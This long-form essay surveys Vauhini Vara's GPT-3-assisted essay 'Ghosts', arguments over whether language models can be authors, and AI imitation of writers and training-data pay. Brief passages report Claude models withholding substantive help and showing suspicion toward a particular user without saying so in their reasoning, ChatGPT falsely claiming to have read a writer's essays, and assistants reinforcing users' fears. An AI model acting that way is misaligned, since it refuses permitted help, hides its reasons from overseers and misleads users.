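# Vauhini Vara on AI, authorship and creative labor

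## Vauhini Vara and the making of "Ghosts"

Vauhini Vara is an American novelist and technology journalist. In August 2021 the literary magazine *The Believer* published "Ghosts", an essay about the death of her older sister that she wrote partly with OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text by predicting what comes next. "Ghosts" appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to language models, and it became one of the first widely read literary works made with one. Vara has since returned to it repeatedly in essays, interviews and a book, partly because many readers took it to mean something she had not intended.

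Vara grew up in Saskatchewan, Oklahoma and a suburb of Seattle, she told Longreads in 2026. She came to the subject as a reporter. According to *Journalism*, her dated list, she reported for *The Wall Street Journal* from 2004 to 2013, then edited and wrote business coverage for *The New Yorker*'s website until 2015. In 2017 she profiled Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, for *The California Sunday Magazine*. Her novel *The Immortal King Rao* (2022), in which one character's brain connects directly to the internet, was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. She published a story collection, *This Is Salvaged*, in 2023. *Searches: Selfhood in the Digital Age* (2025) alternates chapters about her life and reporting with chapters built from her use of technology products, such as ten years of her Google searches. It reprints "Ghosts" and includes conversations with ChatGPT about the manuscript.

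All seven pieces on her list for 2025 are about AI. They include a profile of a publishing startup that wants to sell endlessly customizable books, an investigation of AI in schools, and an essay on OpenAI's likely turn to advertising. In 2026 she wrote about AI-generated text in major newspapers and in a literary magazine, and profiled Pangram, which makes software for detecting such text.

### How GPT-3 continues a text

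OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The company had trained the program on an enormous amount of writing until it could estimate which word was likely to follow any stretch of text. To produce a page, the program assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Vara used GPT-3 through the Playground, a web page then open only by invitation. She typed a prompt into a box and clicked a button, and GPT-3 extended the text. The continuation tends to match the prompt's style, because in most human writing a flat sentence is followed by another flat one. GPT-3's only information about Vara's family was what she typed, so every detail it added was a guess based on what such stories usually contain. GPT-3 also picks words partly by chance, so one prompt can yield many different continuations.

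OpenAI built ChatGPT on similar models but trained it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so it tends to treat the same input as a message to answer. In Literary Hub's *Chatbot vs. Writer*, an interview from soon after ChatGPT's release, Vara explained that a user could ask it to continue a text, but that it did this less well than the tool she had used. Its prose also disappointed her, and had much less of the strangeness that first drew her to GPT-3. In *The Intractable Courtship Between AI Language Models and Writers*, an excerpt from *Searches*, she recalls pointing out ChatGPT's clichés, asking it to try again and getting new clichés. Sil Hamilton, an AI researcher at McGill University, told her that the further training was probably the cause, since OpenAI wanted a safe, corporate tone. Joanne Jang, who managed model behavior at OpenAI, rejected that explanation.

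### Nine attempts

Vara got access to the Playground by messaging Altman, whom she knew from the profile, according to Anna Wiener's review of *Searches* in *The New Yorker*. She first experimented with her own fiction, but the results did not excite her. Then, she recalled in a 2026 talk for the Internet Archive, she began to wonder how a company would eventually market the technology. She guessed it would be sold as a product that gives people words when they are at a loss for them. As a professional writer, she was seldom at a loss, but she had never managed to write about her sister, who died in 2001 of Ewing sarcoma, a cancer, while they were both in college.

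Vara developed the method as she went, before she knew she was writing an essay. She typed an opening and had GPT-3 continue it. She read the result, deleted GPT-3's words, added more of her own, and had GPT-3 continue again. *The Believer* printed nine of these versions in order, with her sentences in bold and GPT-3's in ordinary type. Vara writes in her introduction to *Ghosts* that she and her editor changed GPT-3's text only by adding paragraph breaks and shortening a few of the stories, so the falsehoods stayed in.

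Her first prompt was a 24-word sentence giving the diagnosis and each sister's year in high school. GPT-3 returned a little over two hundred words about a girl who plays lacrosse. The sister goes in and out of hospital, gets the all-clear and joins the narrator's team for a season, and the story ends with "She's doing great now." The school years are inconsistent, since the prompt has a freshman and a junior, but by the time of the recovery the sister is a senior and the narrator is still a freshman. Vara told Literary Hub that the happy ending was hard to read, and that she responded to it less as a writer than as a person whose story had come out wrong.

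In the second prompt, Vara adds that her sister died four years later, and GPT-3's continuation turns into a memoir of long-distance running that ends with a bearded stranger holding a six-pack of beer. In the third, she adds her return to Stanford, where she felt like a ghost. The continuation begins well, describing a body that has died without telling its owner, but then a professor of creative writing sits down on a library bench and declares his love. The fourth prompt adds one sentence, about her sister appearing in her dreams. The continuation is about grief for a full paragraph, in which the narrator resents a therapist for trying to make her feel better, before it moves on to a roommate's wedding.

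In the fifth attempt, Vara tested GPT-3 by writing that she had never been able to conjure her sister and remembered only a small set of details, then stopping at the colon. GPT-3 added dark eyes and long thin fingers, and called these details "universal to all sisters". Her sister did have both, as Vara told This American Life, the public radio program that adapted the essay, but they were not what Vara would have written. In the sixth attempt, at the same point in the sentence, Vara lists her sister's loud laugh, bossiness and swagger, broad nose and curly hair, then describes what the illness did to the hair and the nose.

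That substitution most clearly shows how Vara thinks the method worked. She writes in *Searches* that the model's falsehoods pushed her to assert her own consciousness by writing against them. She kept deleting even lines she admired, including a sentence in the seventh attempt about her sister holding her hand, because they described events that never happened.

By the eighth attempt, the story is very different from the lacrosse one. Vara's part now includes a childhood game of holding one's breath past cemeteries, which her dying sister refuses to play, and the day their mother announced that she was leaving and told the girls to choose a parent. In GPT-3's continuation, nobody recovers. It lists what the narrator has lost, including her right arm, her tongue, her future and her parents. It moves on to an astronaut adrift without a tether, then to a ghost in a spaceship hurtling through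 the universe, a phrase that repeats until the text breaks off mid-sentence.

Loops like this were a common fault in models of that generation. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the most likely continuation is another repetition. Vara told This American Life that the passage felt more obviously machine-made than any other part of the essay, and that it also reminded her of grief as she had known it, going round and round without understanding. Seeing it on the page was almost a relief, and she felt able to come out on the other side.

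Vara's explanation for the change across the attempts was that "Candor, apparently, begat candor." This is plausible given how the model works, but the nine attempts cannot establish it, because each prompt was both franker and longer than the one before, and a longer prompt gives the model more information. Progress was also uneven. The second and third prompts were more honest than the first, but the model responded to them with a beer-drinking stranger and a lovestruck professor.

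Vara wrote almost all of the ninth attempt. Her roughly nine hundred words are about a tape of advice that her sister left her and the things her sister had taught her, including how to read and how to lie believably to their parents. GPT-3 wrote the last fifteen words, which add math and storytelling to the list and end with "she taught me to exist." According to This American Life, Vara had GPT-3 generate six pages of possible endings and picked the one that felt right. Her introduction to the essay mentions the cuts and the paragraph breaks but not this selection. The selection matters when deciding whom to credit, because Vara chose the original ending even though GPT-3 wrote it.

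### Attraction and unease

Vara's 2021 introduction to "Ghosts" shows that she was uneasy about AI even then, though her later writing is much more concerned with the companies behind the models. She describes taking her laptop to bed, hearing her husband, also a writer, mutter his disapproval, and feeling that there was something "illicit" about what she was doing. Both of them made their living by writing, and "technological capitalism", her name for an economy in which technology companies profit from people's communication and relationships, was already slowly suffocating their craft. A machine that could do their work for a fraction of the cost felt like a threat.

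Vara was "irresistibly attracted" to GPT-3 because it offered her words, "without judgment", when she had none of her own. Part of the appeal was literary. She had read a fake dating column that *The New York Times* generated with GPT-3, in which a couple goes out for dinner, then drinks, then dinner again, and she thought it the most accurate example of the genre she had ever seen. But GPT-3 attracted her mainly because it could keep writing when she could not.

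Vara did not try to reconcile these two attitudes. She saw AI as an economic threat to writers as a group, but it had also helped her privately with a subject she had avoided for almost twenty years. When PEN America's 2025 interview *Vauhini Vara* asked how her perception had changed since her early sense of threat, she was not sure that it had. She still considered AI a threat, though she now put more weight on people's power to decide what becomes of it.

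### Reception and the revised ending

"Ghosts" reached far more people than experimental essays usually do. *This American Life* broadcast an adaptation in December 2021, and *The Best American Essays 2022* reprinted the text. Vara also turned it into a play, *Ghost Variations*, which, according to her website, the Denver Center for the Performing Arts selected for its 2024 Colorado New Play Summit. Shelby Hinte, who interviewed Vara for *Write or Die*, had taught the essay almost since she first read it, using it to get students to write what they found too hard to write.

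Vara had expected a backlash but did not get one. Instead, the praise troubled her, as did the prospect that people would take her for an advocate of AI literature. She told the Internet Archive audience that she thought of the essay as being about both how GPT-3 captured something of human grief and how it ultimately failed to express hers. Many readers noticed only the first. They thought it was cool that a writer had collaborated with an AI model and that the result was moving, but they were not much interested in the critique she had meant to embed.

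The radio version shows how easily this could happen. Its producer understood the method well and drew out Vara's view that she could not claim to have done it all alone. Yet the segment closes by praising the essay's final sentence, which GPT-3 wrote, as good writing. Other readers saw the piece more as Vara did. An appreciation on the website A Personal Anthology calls it a story entirely about Vara's own feelings, with the tool secondary to the person. The misreading recurred with her next book. New Books Network's *Who Owns These Tools?* reports her saying that several reviewers of *Searches* seemed to mistake her engagement with ChatGPT for an uncritical embrace.

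Vara came to think that "Ghosts" needed context, and *Searches* surrounds it with chapters that provide some. She also revised the essay for the book, where the ninth attempt contains no text from GPT-3 and the last lines are her own. In the Internet Archive talk, she explained that the old ending was ambiguous, since a reader could suppose that the model deserved the last word for expressing her grief better than she could. The larger reason, she writes in the *Searches* excerpt, is that the essay was supposed to be as much about what technological capitalism promises as about "the perversion, and ultimate betrayal, of that promise".

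Vara took back the ending of "Ghosts" because of what its position implied about who was in charge. The quality of GPT-3's writing does not seem to have been the issue, since she still held that it had produced the essay's best lines in *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer*, her 2023 essay for *WIRED*, which Longreads excerpted. The revision makes her argument clearer but leaves a less complete record of the experiment, because it removes the final step of the original procedure, in which GPT-3 completes the ninth prompt. *The Believer*'s website still carries the 2021 text, with GPT-3's fifteen words at the end.

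## Whether a language model can be an author

In her 2021 introduction to "Ghosts", Vara wrote that she "authored" the sentences in bold and that GPT-3 "filled in the rest". She has defended that distinction ever since, though not always on the same grounds.

Vara's main argument, in *Searches*, is that a language model's text has no author, however good it is. She argues that writing puts one person's perspective into words for a reader, and that a language model has no perspective and doesn't know whom it is addressing.

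### Perspective and reader

For Vara, an individual perspective is what the world is like from where one particular person stands. Her favorite description of writing comes from Proust's *Swann's Way*. The narrator remembers riding in a coach as a child and watching three distant steeples that seemed to change places as the road curved. He felt a delight he could not explain, so he borrowed a pencil and wrote a page about what he had seen, which relieved him. Vara concludes from this that a writer's words do not exist until the writer tries to find them. She also cites Zadie Smith's 2007 essay "Fail Better", in which Smith calls style "the only possible expression of a particular human consciousness".

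These examples support only half of Vara's argument, because the boy in the coach is writing for nobody. The other half concerns the reader. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of language models, argues that a model produces text without any intent to convey something to someone, and without any representation of the reader's state of mind. The reason it gives, which Bender quotes in a later post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, is that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

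Vara developed the point in Counter Craft's *Processing*, a 2025 interview. She has a mental model of the other person when she talks to someone, and of an imagined reader when she writes a book. In her view, a language model's output looks like the result of this process but isn't. For the same reason, she is wary of people who would never let ChatGPT write their novel but think it is fine for an email to their child's teacher.

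Plenty of writing, such as the instructions for assembling a bookcase, has an author without expressing a consciousness in Smith's sense. Vara would probably reply that even these instructions are subjective, since she told Shelby Hinte that all communication is subjective, including a news article. In that case, Smith's standard describes good literary style rather than the minimum for being an author, and Vara's argument depends mostly on what she says about models.

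### What models represent about their users

In *Searches*, Vara writes that models do not represent the perspective of a potential reader. She made a weaker form of this claim to Counter Craft, saying that models do not conceive of an addressee the way humans do. The stronger claim looks false for current chatbots.

Choi, Huang and colleagues found in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025) that AI assistants form internal representations of their users, which affect how the assistants respond. For instance, an assistant might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's fears.

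Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested whether they could edit such a representation. They asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the person in a conversation, such as their gender, education or intentions. They compressed each model's internal state into 128 numbers and trained a link that passed these to a second copy of the model, so that the copy would give the same answers without having seen the conversation. In one model, changing the numbers flipped 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. It could also change which film the model recommended and how readily it refused a request. However, the edits also flipped 37% of the answers about other traits. The researchers chose the thirteen traits in advance, so the experiment cannot show how completely the models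 represent a user.

Leading models' responses also depend on who is asking. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models tasks unrelated to the user's identity and varied that identity across 280 people. Most average effects were small, but a few people stood out, including Emily Bender, the first author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. When the user appeared to be Bender, Claude Sonnet 5 showed suspicion of borderline requests 14 percentage points more often than for members of the general public, and gave substantive help 13 points less often. The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning.

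Some of this evidence is weak. Earlier studies often relied on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something, such as a user's age, from a model's internal state. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that predictions based only on the wording of the conversation did as well as well-known probes for user demographics. Those probes therefore cannot establish whether a model represents its user. Holmov and colleagues' result is stronger because they changed the representation and the model's behavior changed with it.

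Models seem worse at anticipating how a person will reply. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had models write the user's next message after an assistant's answer. Letting the models choose words more randomly helped, but even then at most 22% of the messages followed up on what the assistant had said.

So a chatbot can pick up a good deal about its reader. This is not surprising, since people wrote the letters and forum posts in its training data to other people, and predicting that text well means keeping track of who is being addressed. But writing for a reader also involves having something to tell them, and none of these experiments measures that. The experiments refute neither Vara's weaker claim nor her claim about communicative intent.

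### Whether the words mean anything

Vara goes further in *Searches*, where she describes a model's language as "all signifier, stripped of significance" and any significance a reader finds there as a mirage. The best philosophical defense of this view is Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that the same holds for all words, because which conventions apply also depends on the speaker. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the trunk of a car. They conclude that language models lack the necessary intentions, so their output is strictly meaningless, although people can still learn true things from it.

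Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think this standard is too high. If Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true, whether or not Claude has a mind. One of their reasons is that complaints about chatbots' false statements make sense only if those statements mean something. For example, when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her essays, it falsely claimed to have read every word and quoted lines that were not in them.

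The same goes for Vara, who threw out GPT-3's sentences about her sister because they were untrue. A meaningless string of words cannot be untrue. She would do better to stop calling the meaning a mirage and say that the sentences had meaning, although nobody meant anything by them. Her argument about authorship requires only that claim, and Stone and Stojnić's position allows it because they set aside the question of whether Claude itself means anything by its words.

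### The hand and the haiku

The hardest case for Vara is a sentence she loved, which GPT-3 wrote in the seventh attempt at "Ghosts". As the sisters drive home from Clarke Beach, the narrator's sister takes her hand, which the narrator calls "the hand I write with, the hand I am writing this with". Vara told Counter Craft that the line impressed her because people often say a model cannot write truly about having a body, yet this one had produced something fairly profound about bodies, loss and grief. In *WIRED* in 2023, she counted it among the best lines in the essay.

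But Vara's sister never took her hand like that. Vara found it hard even to imagine, because the two "were never so sentimental", and she suspects she liked the line as a kind of wish fulfillment.

A reader can judge the quality of a sentence from the page, but whether it has an author depends on how it was produced. The line about the hand needs an "I", but the sentence is false if the "I" is Vara, and GPT-3 has no hand. Northup reports in *After working, writing with AI, Vara concludes only humans are human*, an account of a 2023 lecture, that Vara kept GPT-3's original ending for a similar reason: a sister who "taught me to exist" was a joke that the machine could never understand. The joke works only for readers who know that a machine wrote the line.

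This explains why the sentence had to come out of a memoir, but a novelist could have kept it, since nobody expects the hands in a novel to be real. For fiction, Vara can rely only on the missing perspective, and it is less obvious that readers will mind that. She has said that it is still unsettled whether the falsehood matters to a reader.

Vara found an easier case in her father, who grows mangoes in his yard. He sent her a photograph of his computer screen, which showed a haiku about them next to ChatGPT's logo, with the note "My Haiku poem!" She tried to decide whether the poem's repetition of "delight" was clumsy or subversive, then realized that her opinion did not matter. She writes that the poem was his because he had brought it into existence and it was in his possession.

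This does not contradict her argument, because neither reason makes him its author in her sense. Someone who commissions a portrait also brings it into existence and owns it, without being its author. The haiku does show that Vara does not think a text without an author is worthless, since it pleased a man who loves his mangoes and he wanted to show it to his daughter.

### Why early ChatGPT was bland

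If quality does not settle authorship, ChatGPT's bad prose is not evidence for Vara's view either, although she has sometimes treated it that way. In her 2023 *WIRED* essay, she blamed the bad prose of ChatGPT at that time on OpenAI's fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. She writes in *Searches* that if the resulting product resembled any single human perspective, it was that of "an extremely well-trained customer-service representative".

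She also tried Sudowrite, a fiction-writing tool that used AI models including the one underlying ChatGPT. She gave it the premise of her darkly comic story "I, Buffalo", in which an alcoholic woman has vomited somewhere in her house and cannot remember where. In Sudowrite's version, the woman resolves to clean up her act.

In Khosla's 2025 interview, *Why Vauhini Vara Used ChatGPT to Write a Book About Big Tech*, Vara gave a second explanation for ChatGPT's blandness, calling it an "anti-originality technology" because it favors the statistically probable. That explanation cannot be complete, since GPT-3 also predicted probable words and she loved it for being strange. The fine-tuning explanation fits her experience better and implies that the blandness was fixable, as she told Counter Craft. Since that interview, readers have failed to tell AI imitations of her prose from her own writing.

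### Many authors or none

By 2025, Vara was wary of defining authorship as one individual human perspective, which she told Khosla was perhaps the most "facile" way to describe it. She has published oral histories under her own name in which every word is someone else's, and the last chapter of *Searches* is a collage of women's answers to a survey. She said that authorship is "always communal" and that the main difference between human and AI authorship is the one between "humans and corporate-owned machines".

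Much of this fits her earlier argument. An oral history contains many perspectives and a language model has none, so she can drop the "one" from "one person's perspective" and keep the rest. Each speaker in an oral history also remains a particular person. A language model is made from many people's words too, but she told Counter Craft that it tries to sound like the average human and so sounds like no real one. Consent also matters to her. She abandoned an essay made of other people's tweets because using them without permission would have repeated what she accuses technology companies of doing.

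The point about ownership fits less well. If a university trained a model and gave it away, no corporation would own it, but it would have no more perspective than ChatGPT does, so by her earlier argument it still could not be an author. People also write for corporations, as Vara did at *The Wall Street Journal*. Ownership is relevant to whose interests a text serves, not to whether it has an author. Vara now seems to care more about those interests. In *Vauhini Vara in Conversation with Tanya Samal*, she said she was not interested in whether machines can write for us. She also refused to call "Ghosts" a collaboration, because she had set out to show the gap between her authorship and what a company's product generates.

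Vara told Hinte that a newspaper article reflects the perspectives of its editors and publication as well as its reporter, and that readers should likewise ask about the institutional perspective behind ChatGPT. If authorship is communal and OpenAI has a perspective, then perhaps OpenAI is ChatGPT's author.

### A character without an author

Vara rejected that conclusion in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2025. She argued that ChatGPT is a fictional character and that neither OpenAI nor the user is its author. OpenAI shapes how the character talks but does not write its lines, and users prompt the lines without choosing them.

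Vara compares ChatGPT with Humbert Humbert, the child abuser who narrates Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita*. Humbert is also a seductive voice with no real person behind it, but Nabokov wrote every sentence he speaks. Unlike ChatGPT's users, who have no novelist to ask about, readers who feel charmed by Humbert can ask what Nabokov is trying to do.

The essay also draws on the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who called the familiar forms of language, such as greetings, orders, letters and novels, "speech genres". Each comes with expectations about who is speaking and to whom. ChatGPT's replies have the form of conversation, so people readily imagine a speaker who isn't there. They did the same with ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s as a caricature of a psychotherapist. It turned users' statements into follow-up questions by matching patterns. Stone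 and Stojnić recount that users felt they were talking with someone sympathetic.

The question of who is responsible for the character's lines, if nobody wrote them, has reached the courts. In August 2025, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide.

An obvious objection is that OpenAI trains the character, decides on its manner, and publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and sound. Choosing a character's temperament is a large part of a novelist's job. Vara's own account supports the objection, since she told Khosla that companies designed ChatGPT to be relentlessly optimistic and that this optimism is not inherent in language models.

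Vara can still maintain that the character ChatGPT has no author, because OpenAI does not know what ChatGPT will say in a given conversation, whereas Nabokov knew what Humbert would say. Someone can still be responsible for what ChatGPT says, since responsibility for a product does not depend on authorship. A carmaker is answerable for faulty brakes even though it did not choose where anyone drives. But people often use "author" to mean both the person who wrote something and the person to blame for it, so a critic who says "ChatGPT has no author" risks giving OpenAI a defense.

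### Choices, accidents and readers

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) reaches a similar view of models in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, where he describes art as the result of many choices. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt only about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one of them, which is derivative. Like Vara, he holds that language requires an intention to communicate.

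Chiang's test makes authorship a matter of degree, while Vara's does not. By his test, the first attempt at "Ghosts" is mostly GPT-3's and the ninth is almost wholly Vara's. She even selected GPT-3's closing words in the ninth, and Chiang gives credit for selection. He accepts that the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than a hundred thousand images to arrive at twenty, could deserve to be called an artist. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), a reply in *The Atlantic*, objected that Chiang leaves no room for the many ways someone might use the technology. Chiang leaves a little room, but he doubts that companies want to sell tools that demand as much effort as Miller put in.

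The novelist Christopher Sorrentino works hard on the fiction he writes with language models. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* (2026), he describes abandoning two stale novels and finding that AI made writing fun again. For one story, he had GPT-4 produce about twenty versions of a family sitting down to a holiday meal, then picked eight and revised them line by line. Another story is about twenty pages long, and his exchanges with GPT-2 for it fill more than eighty pages. He often prefers older models because their output is odder. He wondered whether he was abdicating responsibility by letting a model draft so much. But he decides what stays, and he regards the stories as more his own than the novels he gave up.

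Neither Sorrentino nor Vara treats the model as an author, but they handle its inventions differently. While Sorrentino was working on the second story, GPT-2 produced a line of dialogue about someone called Lance, whom he had never thought of. He kept prompting until he learned who Lance was, and Lance's absence came to affect at least four characters. Vara deleted the hand because it had never happened, but Sorrentino was writing fiction and could keep Lance.

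Sorrentino and Vara disagree more deeply about readers. Sorrentino writes that worrying about an imagined reader had ruined his work, and that AI let him stop. Vara sees that reader as half of what makes writing communication, and she told Hinte that a book does not really exist until somebody has read it.

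## Writers' work: imitation, training data and pay

Thomas Rabe, chief executive of the media group Bertelsmann, has suggested that authors could train AI on their own past writing and "generate content like never before". In *Searches*, Vara gives two reasons why this would not work for her. One person's lifetime output is far too little text to train a language model, so any model she fine-tuned on her books would already have been trained on other people's writing. Her past writing also reflects her past self and insights. She concludes that it is "functionally impossible" for ChatGPT or anything like it to produce language close to what she would write at a given moment.

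Vara tested that prediction within a year. For a December 2025 *New Yorker* essay, she competed against a model fine-tuned on her work, and readers who knew her writing could not reliably tell the model's writing from hers.

### Imitating other authors

Vara got the idea from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, and two colleagues. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading graduate programs in creative writing $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. The writers worked from twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions for the same 50 authors.

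The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They excluded from training the passages that the test excerpts were modeled on.

Judges saw two unlabeled excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose which was better written or closer to the author's style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never rated their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt.

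| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Creative-writing students, better written | 27% | 58% |
| Creative-writing students, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models are conversions from the paper's odds ratios, which make the same results look more dramatic. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, this is the same as squaring the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. For writing quality, the students' ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87, where 1 means no preference.

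The reversal is still large. On writing quality, readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors. Training on more of an author's text made no clear difference. Pangram, the detection software, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, compared with the $25,000 the students would earn for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not include the human work of turning raw output into a publishable book.

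These results are easy to overstate. The study compared the models' imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz with imitations by students, not with the writers' own work. The instructions also specified what happened in each excerpt, so neither the students nor the models had to invent a story. The three models date from 2024, so prompting alone may work better now.

### Vara's own trial

Vara persuaded Chakrabarty to fine-tune a model on her work. The model received summaries of scenes she had written and produced its own versions. She then gave seven readers four passages, two of them hers, and none identified more than half correctly. The readers included the novelist Karan Mahajan, a friend who has read her work for about twenty years.

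A reader who guesses which two of four passages are human-written has six pairs to choose from, and so a one in six chance of sorting all four correctly. Seven guessers would all fail about 28% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with guessing, or with slight skill. It is evidence against the idea that Vara's friends can reliably recognize her prose. If each had had an even chance of sorting all four passages correctly, the chance of all seven failing would have been less than 1%.

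Vara also made the task harder by picking some passages of her own because she thought they could pass for AI, she said in a conversation with Mahajan, Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*. The result horrified and fascinated her. She prides herself on doing something new in each project, and would have expected a model to be able to imitate her first novel, which it had absorbed, but here it had imitated a book she had not yet published.

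The trial weakens her claim in *Searches* without quite refuting it. A model trained on her past work produced sentences that people close to her accepted as her current ones. But the summaries came from her unpublished novel, so the model only had to supply the style, not guess what she would want to write about now. A fairer test of the original claim would give the model no summary and ask it what Vara might write next, though it is hard to see how anyone would score the answer.

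### Nunez, Díaz and Ngũgĩ

Two of the novelists Chakrabarty's models had imitated, Sigrid Nunez and Junot Díaz, objected to the results when Vara wrote about them. An author is well placed to say that an imitation is unfaithful to her work, but the study measured what other people would rather read, and she has no more authority on that than they do. Vara conceded in the essay that authors cannot stop AI fiction if readers prefer it.

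Mahajan made the same point to Literary Hub, suggesting that style may matter more to authors than to readers. He said he might choose an AI-generated book with less of Vara's voice but a better plot over a book by Vara with a weak plot. Vara replied that nobody can separate style from the rest of a book, because the choice of words depends on the narrator's consciousness, the community around it, the politics of the story and the person it addresses. This describes her own writing well, but it is harder to defend as a claim about what readers notice, since Chakrabarty's method separated content from style and readers liked the results.

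In the *New Yorker* essay, Vara turned from the individual writer to the collective view of literature held by Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, the Kenyan novelist who gave up writing fiction in English for Gikuyu. Ngũgĩ believed that a language holds a people's memory of its history, and that a story belongs to the people who share that memory as well as to its teller. In the 1970s he helped peasants and workers in the village of Kamiriithu stage a play in Gikuyu, which they revised together in rehearsal. The government banned the play and jailed him.

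This gives Vara an answer that does not depend on readers being able to tell human writing from a machine's. If literature is something people do with one another, a blind test leaves out most of it, because readers aren't told who is speaking or to whom. This answer also differs somewhat from her earlier account of writing as one person's perspective. Its weakness is that readers can form a community around anything they have all read, including a novel by a machine. Her argument is stronger against books generated for a single reader, because nobody else will have read them.

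A skeptic could call this a fallback position, adopted after losing the contest over quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a follow-up based partly on interviews with the writers in such an experiment, reports that many of them did fall back in this way, beginning to locate the value of writing in process and intention after they learned that they had preferred AI text. Vara's case is a little different because she was already arguing before the trial that quality does not settle authorship. But she had also held that a model could not come close to her style, and she can no longer rely on that claim.

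### Consent and pay

Vara objects to AI companies training their models on writers' work without consent or payment. Licensing deals between AI companies and publishers may do little to fix this for the writers themselves, as she learned from one such deal.

In May 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, licensed its archives to OpenAI. The *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth $250 million over five years, part of it in credits for OpenAI's technology. Vara had published more than five hundred articles in the paper, and she wrote to the reporters' union to ask what rights she had over them. While she waited for an answer, the paper laid off eight reporters. The union's executive director, Tim Martell, replied that he did not know the details of the deal, but that OpenAI could use anything published under her byline if it had access to all the paper's content. He attached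 the agreement that new employees sign, which gives the *Journal* all "right, title, and interest" in their journalism, and Vara had probably signed one.

So News Corp gave the consent and received the payment. Vara had signed away her articles years before anyone thought of selling them as training data. She still judged OpenAI's approach fairer than Google's, which used publishers' reporting in its search summaries without paying for it. She also had some sympathy for the head of *Le Monde*, Louis Dreyfus, who said the companies would use his paper's content even without an agreement.

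Novelists usually keep their copyrights, so they are in a stronger position than staff reporters. But when an author fine-tunes a model on her own books, as Rabe proposed, her consent covers the fine-tuning but not the model's earlier training.

Vara has imagined a model that avoids this, trained only on the work of people who agreed to it, and judged it impossible. The obvious difficulty is scale, since, as she notes in *Searches*, models become more accurate with more text, and companies were already running short of what is freely available online. Her judgment holds better as a claim about the market than as a claim that no such model could work at all. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released small models trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, which performed about as well as some earlier models of similar size. But these models can't compete with the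 ones people pay for, and granting an open license years ago is not the same as agreeing to train an AI.

She also worries that readers' money will go to technology companies instead of authors. An author gets part of the price of a novel, but when someone pays for an AI subscription and asks for a story, the company keeps all the money, even if the story owes its style to living authors. Writers as a group would lose out, even if the stories were good.

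### Sudowrite's users

Some writers welcome the tools. When Sudowrite's chief executive, James Yu, announced a product that he said could generate a whole novel within days, many authors scorned it. Vara joined an online group for the company's fans to find out what they liked about it. She found hobbyists, fan fiction writers and a few published genre authors, who felt under attack and thought the literary authors' outrage was classist and perhaps ableist. Elizabeth Ann West, who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* spin-offs for a living and was then on Sudowrite's payroll, was proud to be "a criminal against the arts" if everyone could now write the book they had dreamed of. One mother disliked the stories on sale for her son and was making him an adventure tale of her own.

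This made Vara think that tools sold to writers might appeal more to people who think of themselves as readers, and that a new generation of "reader-writers" might use them to produce the stories they want while professional authors mostly abstain. For such people, she writes, it might not matter that the tools are parrots as long as they parrot well enough.

The users' reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks only trained writers should make books. It does not answer the complaint about pay, because the maker of a worthwhile tool can still owe money to the people whose work went into it. The mother's story takes little from anyone, but if millions of families did the same, children's authors would lose sales to Sudowrite or a company like it.

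### The law and the remedies

As of late 2026, US law has no settled rule on whether training a model on books requires permission. The answer depends on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without a license, and especially on whether the copying harms the market for the original.

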